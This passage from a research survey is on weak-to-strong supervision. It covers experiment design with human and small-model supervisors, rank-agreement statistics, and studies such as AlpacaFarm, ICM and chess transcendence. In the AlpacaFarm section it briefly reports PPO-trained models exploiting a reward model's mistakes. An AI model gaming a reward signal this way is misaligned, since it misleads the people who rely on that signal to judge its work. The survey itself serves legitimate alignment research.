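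Agreement with the weak labels is a reasonable stopping rule but a biased way to choose between settings, because it favours whichever settings weaken the confidence loss most. It is better to choose the settings on a separate development task, using a small supervisor and correct answers, and then use them unchanged with both kinds of supervisor. This may give the small supervisor an advantage, but a laboratory that relied on small-model results would choose its settings the same way.

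A subtler leak comes from the confidence loss, which sets its cut-off during training so that half of each batch counts as "yes". This suits a dataset that researchers have balanced, but a real supervisor may not know the true balance. If the experimenters would not know it either, they have to estimate it from the supervisor's labels, and people who say "correct" too often will skew the estimate.

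### Adding control arms and fixing the analysis in advance

Two sets of artificial labels help separate the effect of the number of errors from the effect of their pattern. One is the equal-accuracy control, in which researchers start with the correct answers and flip labels at random until the error rate equals the supervisors'. Burns and colleagues ran a similar test on science questions, using simple classifiers trained on a model's internal features. When the supervisor used a subset of the student's own features, so that the student could reproduce its errors perfectly, the student improved very little on it. When the labels instead had random errors at the same rate, the student became much more accurate than its labels.

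Random errors can, however, do more harm than other kinds. Wen and colleagues found that labels a model had produced for itself gave substantially better results than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy. They suspect that the self-produced labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely. A team therefore has to run the control rather than assume that random errors are the best case.

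The class-rate control copies how often people err on each kind of item but still chooses the items at random. For example, people who trust whatever they read might accept 90% of correct solutions and 60% of flawed ones, which would make them 65% accurate on a balanced set. Because they label most solutions of both kinds "correct", a student that learned only these rates and answered with the likelier label would call everything correct and score 50%. With random errors at the same overall accuracy, the likelier label would always be right. Two supervisors at 65% can therefore need quite different methods, because restoring the balance between the classes would help a great deal with the trusting people's errors and hardly at all with the random ones.

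Before collecting the labels, the researchers should preregister the experiment by filing a dated public plan. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* preregistered its experiment on annotators. The plan should list the methods and their settings, the rule for choosing the small model, the grounds for excluding people, the number of training runs and the measure of agreement. It should also set the minimum difference for a swap in the ranking to count. With several methods and tasks, someone free to drop a task afterwards can make almost any result look like agreement or disagreement.

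### A worked design and its cost

The five methods could be plain fine-tuning, filtering by confidence, the confidence loss, first training the student on unlabelled text, and prompting the student with labelled examples instead of fine-tuning it. Prompting is worth including because it works so differently from the other four. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, prompting with weak labels did poorly for smaller students but rivalled or beat plain fine-tuning for the largest ones.

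The tasks would be the pairs of blog posts, solutions to school maths problems, and the surgery sentences from *FindTheFlaws*. Wen and colleagues had 5,531 maths solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on correct labels judged 78% of them correctly. Many adults could beat that with enough time, so people would get one minute per solution. A weakness of this task is that the time limit will cause more errors from haste than from ignorance. The surgery set has 1,813 sentences on which most experts agreed, and 69% of them are correct, so the score should be balanced accuracy.

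Two separate panels of people and two small models from different families each label every item. Comparing the panels shows how much the ranking depends on who signed up, which repeated training runs can't show.

| Task | Items each panel labels | Test items | Assumed time per item | People per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1.5 minutes | 24 |
| Maths solutions | 2,400 | 2,000 | 1 minute | 24 |
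| Surgery sentences | 1,000 | 400 | 1 minute | 20 |

On the first two tasks, the researchers use 2,000 labels for training and hold back 400 for the stopping rule. On the surgery task, they use 800 and hold back 200. They train the small supervisors on the remaining items, with their correct answers. Nobody labels more than 100 items, so that one person's habits can't dominate. The panels need 136 people, which means recruiting 170 if the researchers exclude a fifth of them.

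The experiment uses six sets of labels: two from people, two from small models and two controls. Each set is used with five methods on three tasks, with three training runs per combination, for a total of 270 runs. The ordinary ceiling and the adjusted ceiling for the text-training method add 18 runs. The costs below use the $15 an hour that Xu and Malkin paid. The platform fee and the price of a training run are assumptions.

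| Item | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the experiment | 11,600 labels, 233 hours | $3,500 |
| Labels from people later excluded | 2,900 labels, 58 hours | $875 |
| Practice and screening | 170 people, 20 minutes each | $850 |
| Pilot | 900 labels, 17.5 hours | $260 |
| Platform fee | assumed to be a third of pay | $1,830 |
| Training | 288 runs at an assumed $10 | $2,880 |
| Total | | about $10,200 |

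The table leaves out the researchers' time, which would probably cost more than everything in it. The total depends heavily on how long each item takes to label. At five minutes each, the 11,600 labels alone would cost $14,500, and long solutions in law or medicine could easily take that long.

Surgery is the weakest part of the design. Its 400 test sentences give a standard error of about 2.3 points on balanced accuracy, and the real error is larger because sentences from the same solution resemble each other. The task could therefore confirm a large difference between methods but not a small one. If people score close to 50% in the pilot, the team should replace the task before spending the rest of the money.

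### Common failures

Most problems with such an experiment leave some sign in the data, if the researchers kept the records needed to see it.

| Failure | Sign in the data |
|---|---|
| People consult chatbots | Online accuracy is well above that of the supervised group, and people's errors fall on the same items as a chatbot's |
| People click without reading | Accuracy is near 50%, answers come faster than anyone could read, and the written reasons don't fit the items |
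| The supervisors differ in accuracy | PGR differs between them for every method, while the students' own accuracies are close |
| The gap to the ceiling is too small | PGR swings widely between runs although accuracy barely moves |
| The student already knows the task | It scores about the same untrained as after training on any set of labels |
| Correct answers leak into tuning | Methods do much worse on a task that the team did not use while choosing settings |
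| Related items fall on both sides of the split | Scores drop when the team divides the data again by question |
| People favour one answer | The student gives that answer far more often than the correct answers warrant |
| People give nearly every item the top confidence rating | Filtering does no better than keeping the same number of labels at random |
| A few people drive the result | The ranking changes when the team leaves out one person's labels, or differs between the two panels |
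| The ceiling model is poorly trained | PGR rises above 1 for several methods |

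## Measuring whether the two supervisors rank methods alike

A matched experiment scores each method twice, once by the PGR its students reach with labels from the small model and once by the PGR they reach with labels from people. Four measures are useful for judging how alike the two sets of scores are, and they can give very different impressions of the same data.

### Four measures on one example

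Suppose a team tests five methods on one task, with plain fine-tuning as method A (these numbers are invented).

| Method | PGR, small model | PGR, people | Rank, small model | Rank, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (plain fine-tuning) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.20 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.25 | 4 | 3 |
| E | 0.45 | 0.40 | 2 | 1 |

Kendall's tau compares the methods two at a time. A pair is concordant if the same method comes out ahead with both supervisors, and discordant if the order flips. Without ties:

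tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

Five methods make ten pairs. C beats B, D and E with the small model but loses to all three with people, so those three pairs are discordant. The other seven are concordant, so tau is (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. A tau of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means they are reversed. If some methods tie, researchers can use a variant called tau-b. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) gives it as (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T)(P + Q + U)), where P and Q are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, T is the number of pairs tied only in the first ranking, and U is the number tied only in the second.

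Spearman's rho uses the distance each method moves between the rankings. With d for a method's difference in rank and n for the number of methods:

rho = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

C moves three places, B, D and E move one each, and A doesn't move. The squares of these moves add up to 12, so rho is 1 − 72/120 = 0.4, which happens to equal tau here. Rho is usually further from zero than tau, so a rho of 0.8 in one study and a tau of 0.65 in another may reflect about the same level of agreement.

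Sign agreement is 4 out of 4, because every alternative beats plain fine-tuning in both columns. This is weaker evidence than it looks if most methods help anyway. If each method had an 80% chance of beating the baseline with either supervisor, independently, the signs would match for all four methods about 21% of the time.

The small model's winner, C, reaches 0.20 with people, while the best available method, E, reaches 0.40. Selection regret is the difference, 0.20, or 4 points of accuracy if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points. A method picked at random would have averaged 0.26 with people, for an expected regret of 0.14. Random choice would therefore have done better on average than using the small model's results, even though tau and rho are positive and sign agreement is perfect.

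C causes all of the disagreement and regret. Without it, the two supervisors rank the other four methods identically and tau is 1. A team that took the small model's top two methods to a human trial, instead of only the first, would have found E and had zero regret. It therefore helps to report regret for a shortlist of two or three methods as well as for the winner, and to name the methods that changed rank.

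### How little a few methods can show

A tau of 0.4 from five methods is very weak evidence that the two supervisors' rankings are related. Five methods have 120 possible orders, all equally likely if the rankings are unrelated. In 58 of those orders, tau is at least 0.4 or at most −0.4, so the two-sided p-value is 0.48.

The same counting shows how well the rankings must match before chance becomes an implausible explanation.

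| Methods | Two-sided p for a perfect match | Lowest tau with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.083 | none |
| 5 | 0.017 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.87 |
| 8 | below 0.001 | 0.64 |
| 10 | below 0.001 | 0.51 |

With four methods, even identical rankings don't reach significance at the usual 5% threshold. With five, swapping two neighbouring methods in one ranking raises p from 0.017 to 0.083. A high p-value doesn't show that the supervisors disagree, because an experiment this small would often miss real agreement.

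A low p-value is evidence only against the rankings being unrelated, which few people would believe anyway. A laboratory needs to know whether agreement is strong, which requires an interval around tau.

Running the five methods on three tasks helps, but the fifteen results are not independent. If the confidence loss handles human errors badly on one task, it probably does on the others too. A cautious test therefore applies the same shuffle of method names to every task. Variants of a method are not independent either. Keeping the top 20%, 30% and 40% of labels gives three results, but they will tend to rise and fall together.

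### Noise lowers the correlation

PGR varies between training runs, and with human labels it also varies with which labelers signed up. An error in the supervisor's measured accuracy, or in a ceiling that all methods share, changes every PGR on that task but cannot reorder the methods. Noise in each student's accuracy can reorder them, though, and on average it makes two rankings look less alike than they are.

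The size of the effect depends on reliability, the share of the variation between method scores that reflects real differences. Suppose the true PGRs of the methods have a standard deviation of 0.10 and a single run adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.07. Reliability is then 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.07²), or 0.67. For the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores, the expected result is roughly:

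observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability with the small model × reliability with people)

Even if the true PGRs matched perfectly, running each method once with each supervisor would give a correlation of about 0.67. Averaging several runs per method reduces the noise. The figures in the table hold if the true PGRs match perfectly, the noise is the same with both supervisors and the scores are normally distributed.

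| Runs per method | Reliability | Expected Pearson correlation | Expected tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A team with three runs per method could easily get a tau of 0.66 and attribute the disagreement to the small model when noise caused all of it.

Repeated runs also make a correction possible. The researchers take the variance between runs of the same method, divide it by the number of runs, and compare the result with the variance of the methods' average scores:

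reliability = 1 − (variance between runs / number of runs) / variance of the method averages

They then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the observed correlation is 0.60 and both reliabilities are 0.86, the corrected value is 0.70. With five methods, the reliabilities are poorly measured, so the corrected value is a rough guide at best and can even exceed 1. With only one human panel, the correction also doesn't account for chance differences in who signed up.

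Tau has no equally simple correction, but researchers with two human panels can compare the tau between the small model and each panel with the tau between the panels. If tau is 0.6 between the panels and about 0.55 between the small model and each panel, replacing a panel with the small model changes the ranking only slightly more than replacing it with the other panel. If tau between the panels is 0.9, a tau of 0.55 with the small model shows that it is a poor substitute for a human panel.

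Human rankings can be unstable even when the judge stays the same. Deutsch and colleagues studied human scores for text-summarisation systems, 16 in one dataset and 25 in another, with 100 documents in each dataset. They drew two random samples of documents and compared the human rankings of the systems from each. Tau between the two rankings reached only about 0.80 to 0.85.

Noise can also push the correlation up in any one experiment. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021), a paper on scoring machine-written text, warns that human and automatic scores may agree by chance in one round of data collection and not in the next. Using the same test items for both supervisors adds to this risk, because a method that gets lucky on those items will score well under both. If there are enough items, the researchers can score the human-supervised students on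 one half and the students supervised by the small model on the other.

### Putting an interval on tau

Researchers usually use the bootstrap to compute a confidence interval for tau. They draw a new dataset from their own data at random, with replacement, so some entries appear more than once and others not at all. They recompute tau, repeat both steps thousands of times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The interval depends heavily on which units of the data they resample.

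A confidence interval that ignores a source of variation can be far too narrow. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, found this for automatic scores of summaries. They split the systems and documents in half, computed a 95% interval for the correlation between automatic and human scores on one half, and checked whether it contained the correlation on the other. When they redrew only the documents to compute the interval, it did so 58% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. The rate was 76% to 81% when they redrew only the systems, and 82% to 98% when they redrew both.

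In weak-to-strong training the equivalent of a system is a method, and the scores vary with annotators, items and training seeds. Redrawing annotators changes the labels, so the students need retraining, and nobody can afford to do that thousands of times. A workable compromise does the expensive part about ten times:

1. Draw annotators from the panel with replacement and collect the labels they gave. Use the small model's labels for the same items, from a small model fine-tuned afresh with a new seed.
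2. Train a student with every method on each set of labels, again with a new seed. Repeat both steps ten times.
3. Draw ten of these rounds with replacement, and draw the test items with replacement. Compute each method's average PGR with each supervisor, and then tau.
4. Repeat step 3 a few thousand times and take the middle 95% of the values.

All methods should use the same draw of annotators within a round and be tested on the same items within step 3, so that no method gets an easier draw. With five methods, three tasks, two panels and two small models, ten rounds need 600 training runs, or $6,000 at the $10 a run assumed earlier. Three rounds would cost much less but would understate the variation. The same draws also give an interval for selection regret, which may be more useful than the interval for tau.

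Testing a second small model from another family is a better check than fine-tuning the same one again, which does not show what a different model would have done. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had language models choose the better of two answers and took repeated votes from each model. For the Qwen3 models, the errors in these votes were correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 on one benchmark. Going from one vote to five raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. The models were not retrained between votes. Retraining should vary the answers somewhat more, but most of a model's peculiarities probably survive it.

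This procedure keeps the methods fixed, so the interval applies only to the methods in the experiment. A laboratory that wants to trust small-model results for an untried method must redraw the methods too. With five methods, redrawing is nearly useless, because a typical draw contains only three or four different ones. The intervals can be wide even with more methods. For ROUGE-2, a score based on the word pairs a summary shares with a reference text, Deutsch and colleagues found a 95% interval for tau of −0.09 to 0.84 with 16 systems and 100 documents. On another dataset, with 58 systems but only 48 documents, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74.

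Choosing items more carefully cannot make up for having too few methods. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects items for people to label by finding a subset on which several language models agree with one another about as much as they do on the full dataset. Compared with random selection, this cut the error in estimating a model's agreement with people by 18.7% on average. It could save money when a team checks whether people and a small model give the same labels.

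### AlpacaFarm, a real case from 2023

Dubois, Li and colleagues at Stanford (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* as a cheap test bed for methods that learn from preferences, with language models in place of paid annotators. They trained models with the same methods on human and on simulated preferences, ranked the methods under each, and reported a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings.

All the training started from LLaMA 7B, a small model by today's standards, which the team had fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This starting model, SFT 10k, produced pairs of answers to 10,000 instructions, and annotators chose the better answer in each pair. Four methods then learned from both the human and the simulated choices:

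- PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, trains the model to score highly on a reward model while penalising it for drifting too far from its starting point.
- Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one the reward model scores highest.
- Expert iteration fine-tunes the model on answers selected in that way.
- Binary FeedME fine-tunes it on the preferred answer in each pair, without a reward model.

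The human annotators came from Mechanical Turk. Of 34 candidates, the team kept the 16 who agreed best with the researchers on 25 test questions. They later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time, leaving 15, though elsewhere the paper reports 13 crowdworkers. The simulation also had 13 annotators, which were different prompts for three OpenAI models, with five for GPT-4, four for ChatGPT and four for Davinci003. For training, the team flipped 25% of the simulated choices at random.

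Each system's final score was its win rate, the percentage of 805 instructions on which annotators preferred its answer to Davinci003's. Simulated annotators judged the models trained on simulated choices, and people judged those trained on human choices. The paper refers to eleven models, but its results list both scores for only ten, and the scores for those ten reproduce the 0.98.

| System | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
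|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| ChatGPT | 61.4% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| SFT 52k | 39.2% | 40.7% |
| SFT 10k | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Davinci001 | 24.4% | 32.5% |
| LLaMA 7B, not fine-tuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |

People and the simulation rank only two pairs of methods in opposite orders. People ranked SFT 10k (44.3%) above SFT 52k (40.7%), which was trained on about five times as many examples, while the simulation ranked SFT 52k (39.2%) above SFT 10k (36.7%). Each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so this reversal may well be chance. People also ranked PPO (55.1%) above ChatGPT (52.9%), while the simulation ranked ChatGPT (61.4%) above PPO (46.8%).

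Dubois and colleagues understate the mistake for PPO and ChatGPT when they say that neither mistake is major. The difference between the two systems changed by almost 17 points, far more than the sampling error, but a rank correlation counts this as a single swap. Part of the change may be because the simulated annotators tended to favour answers from the model they ran on, and four of them ran on ChatGPT.

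### What the 0.98 shows

Six of the ten systems were not trained on the annotators' choices. GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA were used as released, and both SFT models were trained on example answers. For these six, the two columns differ only in whether people or simulated annotators judged the same finished system. Including GPT-4 and an untuned LLaMA also makes agreement easy, since almost any judge would rank GPT-4 near the top and LLaMA near the bottom.

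The same thing happens in the invented example if the team adds the untrained student, which comes last with both supervisors, and the ceiling model, which comes first with both. Tau rises from 0.4 to 0.71, although both supervisors still rank the original five methods as before.

*Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) compared automatic scores with human ratings of 22 English–German translation systems. In an extreme case, the Pearson correlation between one automatic score, YiSi-2, and the human ratings fell from 0.92 to −0.01 without two outlying systems. Rank correlations are less sensitive to outliers, but they give full credit for correctly ordering easy pairs, in which one system is much better than the other. Deutsch and colleagues therefore suggest computing tau only on pairs with similar automatic scores. When two summarisation systems differed by less than half a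 point on ROUGE-1, a typical size for a published improvement, the automatic order had almost no relation to the human one.

AlpacaFarm's agreement between rankings holds up fairly well against this objection. Without the four ready-made systems, Spearman's rho is still 0.94 and tau is 0.87. The four methods that learned from preferences and their starting point, SFT 10k, rank in the same order in both columns. PPO is the best of them in both, so selection regret is zero. In both columns, Binary FeedME is the only one of the four methods that doesn't beat SFT 10k.

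That is encouraging, but with only four or five methods even a perfect match is limited evidence. Some of the order was luck. In the simulation PPO led best-of-1024 by 1.8 points, and if that were the true difference, a repeat would reverse their order about one time in four. SFT 10k and Binary FeedME were practically tied. Three more methods were tested only in simulation. The team skipped human trials of two of them, Quark and binary reward conditioning, because both had done badly in development, so nobody knows whether human supervisors would also have ranked them low. The third, DPO, tied with PPO in simulation.

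The simulation also worked partly because the team adjusted it after looking at human data. With human preferences, win rates rose as the models scored higher on the reward model, then began to fall because the models were exploiting the reward model's mistakes. A single GPT-4 annotator agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but training on its choices did not produce this fall. Using this annotator also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, the opposite of the human result. To reproduce the fall, the team randomly flipped 25% of the simulated choices, the lowest rate they tried that worked. Adding these errors also improved the ranking of methods. Agreement on individual choices was therefore a poor guide to whether the simulation would rank methods as people did.

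The best settings did not carry over from simulation to human supervision as well as the ranking of methods did. The penalty that keeps PPO close to its starting model worked best at 0.02 with human preferences and at 0.002 in the simulation. A laboratory that copied the simulated setting could have got a worse PPO model, and possibly a different top-ranked method. The trained models did not carry over either. When people judged the PPO model trained on the noisy simulated choices, its win rate was 43%, against 44% for SFT 10k, so they did not see the ten-point gain that the simulated annotators had seen. Training PPO on human choices instead raised its human win rate to 55%.

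The largest limitation for weak-to-strong research is that AlpacaFarm did not test small models, or people, judging work beyond their ability. It assumes access to a model much more powerful than the one under study, and its simulated annotators, which included GPT-4, judged a 7-billion-parameter model. The human annotators were probably not weak supervisors either, since the instructions were mostly simple requests, such as suggesting toys for children. The experiment therefore supports replacing people with strong models when both can judge the work reasonably well.

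### Newer rankings by model judges

Later studies mostly compare how people and language models rank finished systems, without training on the judgments. This is an easier question than the one about methods, but the answers already vary widely. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) reports a Spearman correlation of around 0.95 between automatic rankings and the ranking from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two anonymous answers. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranks systems by comparing each with a single reference model, as AlpacaFarm did with Davinci003. Across twelve reference models, tau with the Arena ranking was only 0.43 to 0.54. The same rankings agreed at 0.91 to 0.96 with a ranking built by comparing all the systems with each other, so a poor choice of reference model can hardly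 explain the disagreement with people.

Han and Kim (2026) preregistered a direct test in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Five language models judged 4,000 Arena comparisons between nine systems, and Han and Kim ranked the systems by each model's verdicts and by the human votes on the same comparisons. They had predicted a median tau above 0.8 between the model and human rankings, but found 0.67. The values ranged from 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna to 0.89 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A tau of 0.89 means the two rankings differ on the order of 2 of the 36 pairs of systems, and 0.17 means they differ on 15.

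Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 are larger and more capable than Haiku, but they did not match people better. Both reached only 0.67, and they ranked Claude Opus 4 fourth, while the voters ranked it seventh. As Han and Kim point out, Arena users' votes don't necessarily reflect correctness, and the larger models may have given more weight to correctness than to style. A matched experiment with an answer key removes this ambiguity.

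Nine systems were again too few to explain the disagreement. Every judge's tau was within the range Han and Kim would expect if its disagreements with the voters were random. They found systematic preferences only when they looked at which companies' systems each judge favoured. They also dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, and ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, which may account for its poor result. Still, a team that had tried only one of these judges could have reported agreement as low as 0.17 or as high as 0.89, depending on the judge. The result of a matched experiment with a single small model could likewise depend on which model is used.

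## What happens when models are trained on labels from non-experts

No published study appears to have trained the same strong student with several weak-to-strong methods, once on labels from non-experts and once on labels from a small model, and reported how well the two rankings of the methods agree. The closest experiments either use both kinds of supervisor but have no answer key, or use only human supervisors.

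### Crowdworkers and a small model on the same comparisons

Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful and harmless of two chatbot replies. They trained OPT-125M, a language model with 125 million parameters, on part of the dataset and had it choose the better reply in each remaining pair. They then trained two copies of a larger model on those remaining pairs, one with OPT-125M's choices and one with the crowdworkers' choices. A separate reward model scored the replies each copy wrote.

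The student trained on the small model's labels did about as well as the one trained on human labels. Across five random splits of the data, a 1.3-billion-parameter student earned an average reward of 4.81 with the small model's labels and 4.67 with human labels. Tao and Li conclude that a small model's feedback can match or even exceed people's. Their results support "match" well, but "exceed" is less certain because the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23 if the runs are independent (the variances across splits were 0.12 and 0.14). The small model's labels also gave better results with students from three other model families and on a summarization task. But when GPT-4 compared replies to 100 prompts for each of five students, it preferred the version trained on the small model's labels about as often as the version trained on human labels.

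The small model and the crowdworkers made the same choice on only 60.6% of the comparisons, so students can do equally well with quite different labels. One possible reason is that results on this task barely depend on the labels, in which case almost any two supervisors would look interchangeable. Tao and Li trained a student on the small model's labels for only the comparisons where it disagreed with the crowdworkers. That student still gained 1.79 points of reward over the pretrained model, compared with 2.61 for a student trained on all of the small model's labels. Some of these labels may have been good, since the reward model agreed with the small model on 44.3% of them. But the pretrained student was not a chat assistant, and it could probably learn a lot from almost any reasonable set of replies. Supervisors with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters also produced nearly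 the same results.

The small model had also learned from crowdworkers in the same pool as the people it replaced, so it was not independent of them. It may have learned their typical preferences but not their random mistakes. In the usual proxy experiment, the small supervisor learns from correct answers instead.

One part of the study compares two methods under both supervisors. Both methods use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model. One method applies DPO directly to the pretrained student, while the other first fine-tunes the student on the preferred replies.

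| Method | Reward, small model's labels | Reward, human labels |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 3.83 | 3.77 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 4.84 | 4.63 |

Fine-tuning the student first improves results under both supervisors, by much more than results varied between splits. This agreement in sign is real, but two unrelated rankings of two methods would match half the time. Fine-tuning also teaches the student to write like a chat assistant, which should help regardless of who chose the replies.

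Tao and Li also varied the DPO setting that restrains how far the student moves from its starting point. With the small model's labels, reward fell as the restraint grew, and human labels produced a similar trend. This is more encouraging than the result in AlpacaFarm, where the best value of a similar setting differed tenfold between simulated and human preferences.

*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) extended this design. It used human labels and small-model labels on the same comparisons, with three preference-learning methods (DPO and two variants, IPO and rDPO). This is the closest existing design to a matched experiment, but it was meant to test whether small-model labels can replace human ones. Three methods would also be too few to establish much about ranking agreement.

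Their main finding concerns confidence. They kept only the comparisons on which the small model saw the largest difference between the two replies. Students trained on the most confident 30% did better than students trained on all the human labels. On the comparisons about helpfulness, the small model's labels beat the human ones only after this filtering. Afzali and colleagues then replaced the filter with a weight on each comparison:

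weight = 2 × (p − 0.5)

Each comparison is weighted according to the probability the small model gives to the reply it prefers. A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.9, and a probability of 0.6 gives a weight of 0.2. With this weighting, a small model trained on 20% of the human labels produced a better student than DPO did using all of them.

This is good evidence that using confidence scores helps with small-model labels, but not that it would help with human labels. The human labels in these experiments had no confidence scores, so the researchers could not filter or weight them in the same way.

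Two other features of the experiment make the lead over human labels hard to interpret. The researchers ran each setting only once, to save compute. They also scored each student by how often a reward model preferred its replies to those of a model that had only been fine-tuned. Each student started as a model fine-tuned on the replies its own supervisor preferred. If the researchers compared each student with that starting model, a supervisor whose labels produced a worse starting model could appear to produce a larger improvement.

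These results may differ from those of Burns and colleagues, who found that students recovered little of the gap on preference data, because the two studies used different measures. Burns and colleagues measured how often a student's judgments matched human preferences, while Tao and Li had a reward model score the text a student wrote. Tao and Li argue that human preferences are too noisy for the first measure to be reliable. They may be right, but their own measure also has a weakness, since a reward model's scores are not human judgments.

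### A model that outperforms its annotators

Wen and colleagues studied human labels on the blog-post task described earlier, where the model is clearly better than people at picking which of two posts a man wrote. The five annotators were native speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. They labelled 48 training pairs with 53.8% accuracy and 100 test pairs with 60% accuracy.

A Llama model trained on correct labels reached 80.5% on this task. It reached 79.7% without any outside labels, using a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM searches for a set of labels that the pretrained model finds coherent, by maximizing this score:

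score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others, calculated as the sum of the log-probabilities it gives to the labels. The score also penalizes contradictions, such as labeling post A as more likely than post B to be by a man and also B as more likely than A. Without this penalty, giving every item the same label could score well. The constant α sets the balance between mutual predictability and the penalty.

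The search starts with a few randomly labelled items, typically eight. At each step, the model labels one item using the current labels as examples, and the algorithm resolves any resulting contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It also sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, mostly early on, so that the search does not get stuck.

Wen and colleagues also gave the model the annotators' labels on the training pairs as examples in its prompt. Accuracy was significantly lower than with ICM, so labels from non-experts can fail to bring out a model's full ability.

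The experiment is less informative about how students learn from weak human labels, because these labels contained almost no information. Five people each labelling 48 pairs would produce 240 labels, so an average of 53.8% corresponds to 129 correct labels. People guessing at random would do at least that well about one time in seven, even if all 240 labels were independent. The blog-post task is therefore a riskier choice for a matched experiment than the 60% on the test pairs suggests, and a team should run a larger pilot before relying on it.

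It also cannot show how methods rank, because only one method, prompting, used the annotators' labels, and no small model supervised the student. ICM does not use those labels, so its success is evidence about what the model had already learned.

Wen and colleagues compared sources of labels on a larger preference task, using the Alpaca dataset. The student reached 65.5% with labels from single human annotators, 65.2% with labels from GPT-4o and 68.0% with ICM. The human and GPT-4o results were the same within the margin of error, but GPT-4o is not a weak supervisor.

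Whether ICM beat human labels also depended on the student and on the quality of the labels. ICM did slightly better than 5,000 of Anthropic's production-grade human labels when the student was Claude 3.5 Haiku, but worse on average when it was the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. On two difficult test sets, most of the reward models scored close to chance, while the Sonnet model trained on the human labels reached 66%. "Human supervision" can therefore mean anything from freelancers' labels that are close to chance to labels from which a strong model learns something it could not work out alone.

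ICM also fails when the labels depend on something the model can't know. Wen and colleagues invented a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. They told the model only to judge which of two poems was better, and ICM did no better than guessing.

Proxy experiments in general seem biased toward methods that give little weight to the supervisor. Their tasks usually have publicly known answers that the student has largely learned already, so these methods can do well. The auxiliary confidence loss discounts the supervisor to some extent. Human raters make mistakes too, but their labels also carry information about what they want. A method that discounts the supervisor could discard that information along with the errors, and an experiment with known answers would not reveal the problem.

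### Chess models that outplay their teachers

In a much larger test of learning from fallible people, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models with 50 million parameters on chess games from the website Lichess. Each model learned to predict the next move from the written record of the game, using only games between players below a certain rating. The researchers then had each model play 300 games against Stockfish, a standard chess program, at three levels of difficulty.

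Models trained on players rated below 1000 and below 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. A third model, trained on players rated below 1500, did not surpass its players.

In both successes, the models outplayed their teachers only at low temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how a language model uses the probabilities it gives to possible next moves. At a temperature of 1, the model plays each move in proportion to its probability. Near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move.

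Suppose 40% of players choose the best move in some position, and the other 60% are split evenly among ten bad ones. A model trained to imitate these players plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At a temperature near 0, it plays the best move almost every time, because no single bad move is as common. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote among the players. They also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a model that exactly reproduces the players' mixture of moves cannot do better on average than the best player.

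The vote goes wrong when people make the same mistake. If 45% of the players choose the same bad move and 40% find the best one, a low-temperature model always plays the bad move because it is the most common. Whether a student model can outperform its human supervisors therefore depends partly on how much the supervisors' errors overlap.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the third model failed because of a lack of variety. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may resemble a player rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble a player rated 2000 who makes them. In positions that occur often enough to compare, players rated below 1500 made less varied moves than the weaker groups did. This fits the explanation but is far from proof, since there were only three groups.

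These results are evidence against the most pessimistic view of human supervision, in which a student can only inherit its supervisors' mistakes. They are less informative about pretrained students, because the chess models learned entirely from the games and could only combine what was in the players' moves. A pretrained student might also exceed its supervisors by using what it learned in pretraining. Lowering the temperature would help less on the yes-no tasks in weak-to-strong research, because researchers normally score the student's most likely answer already.

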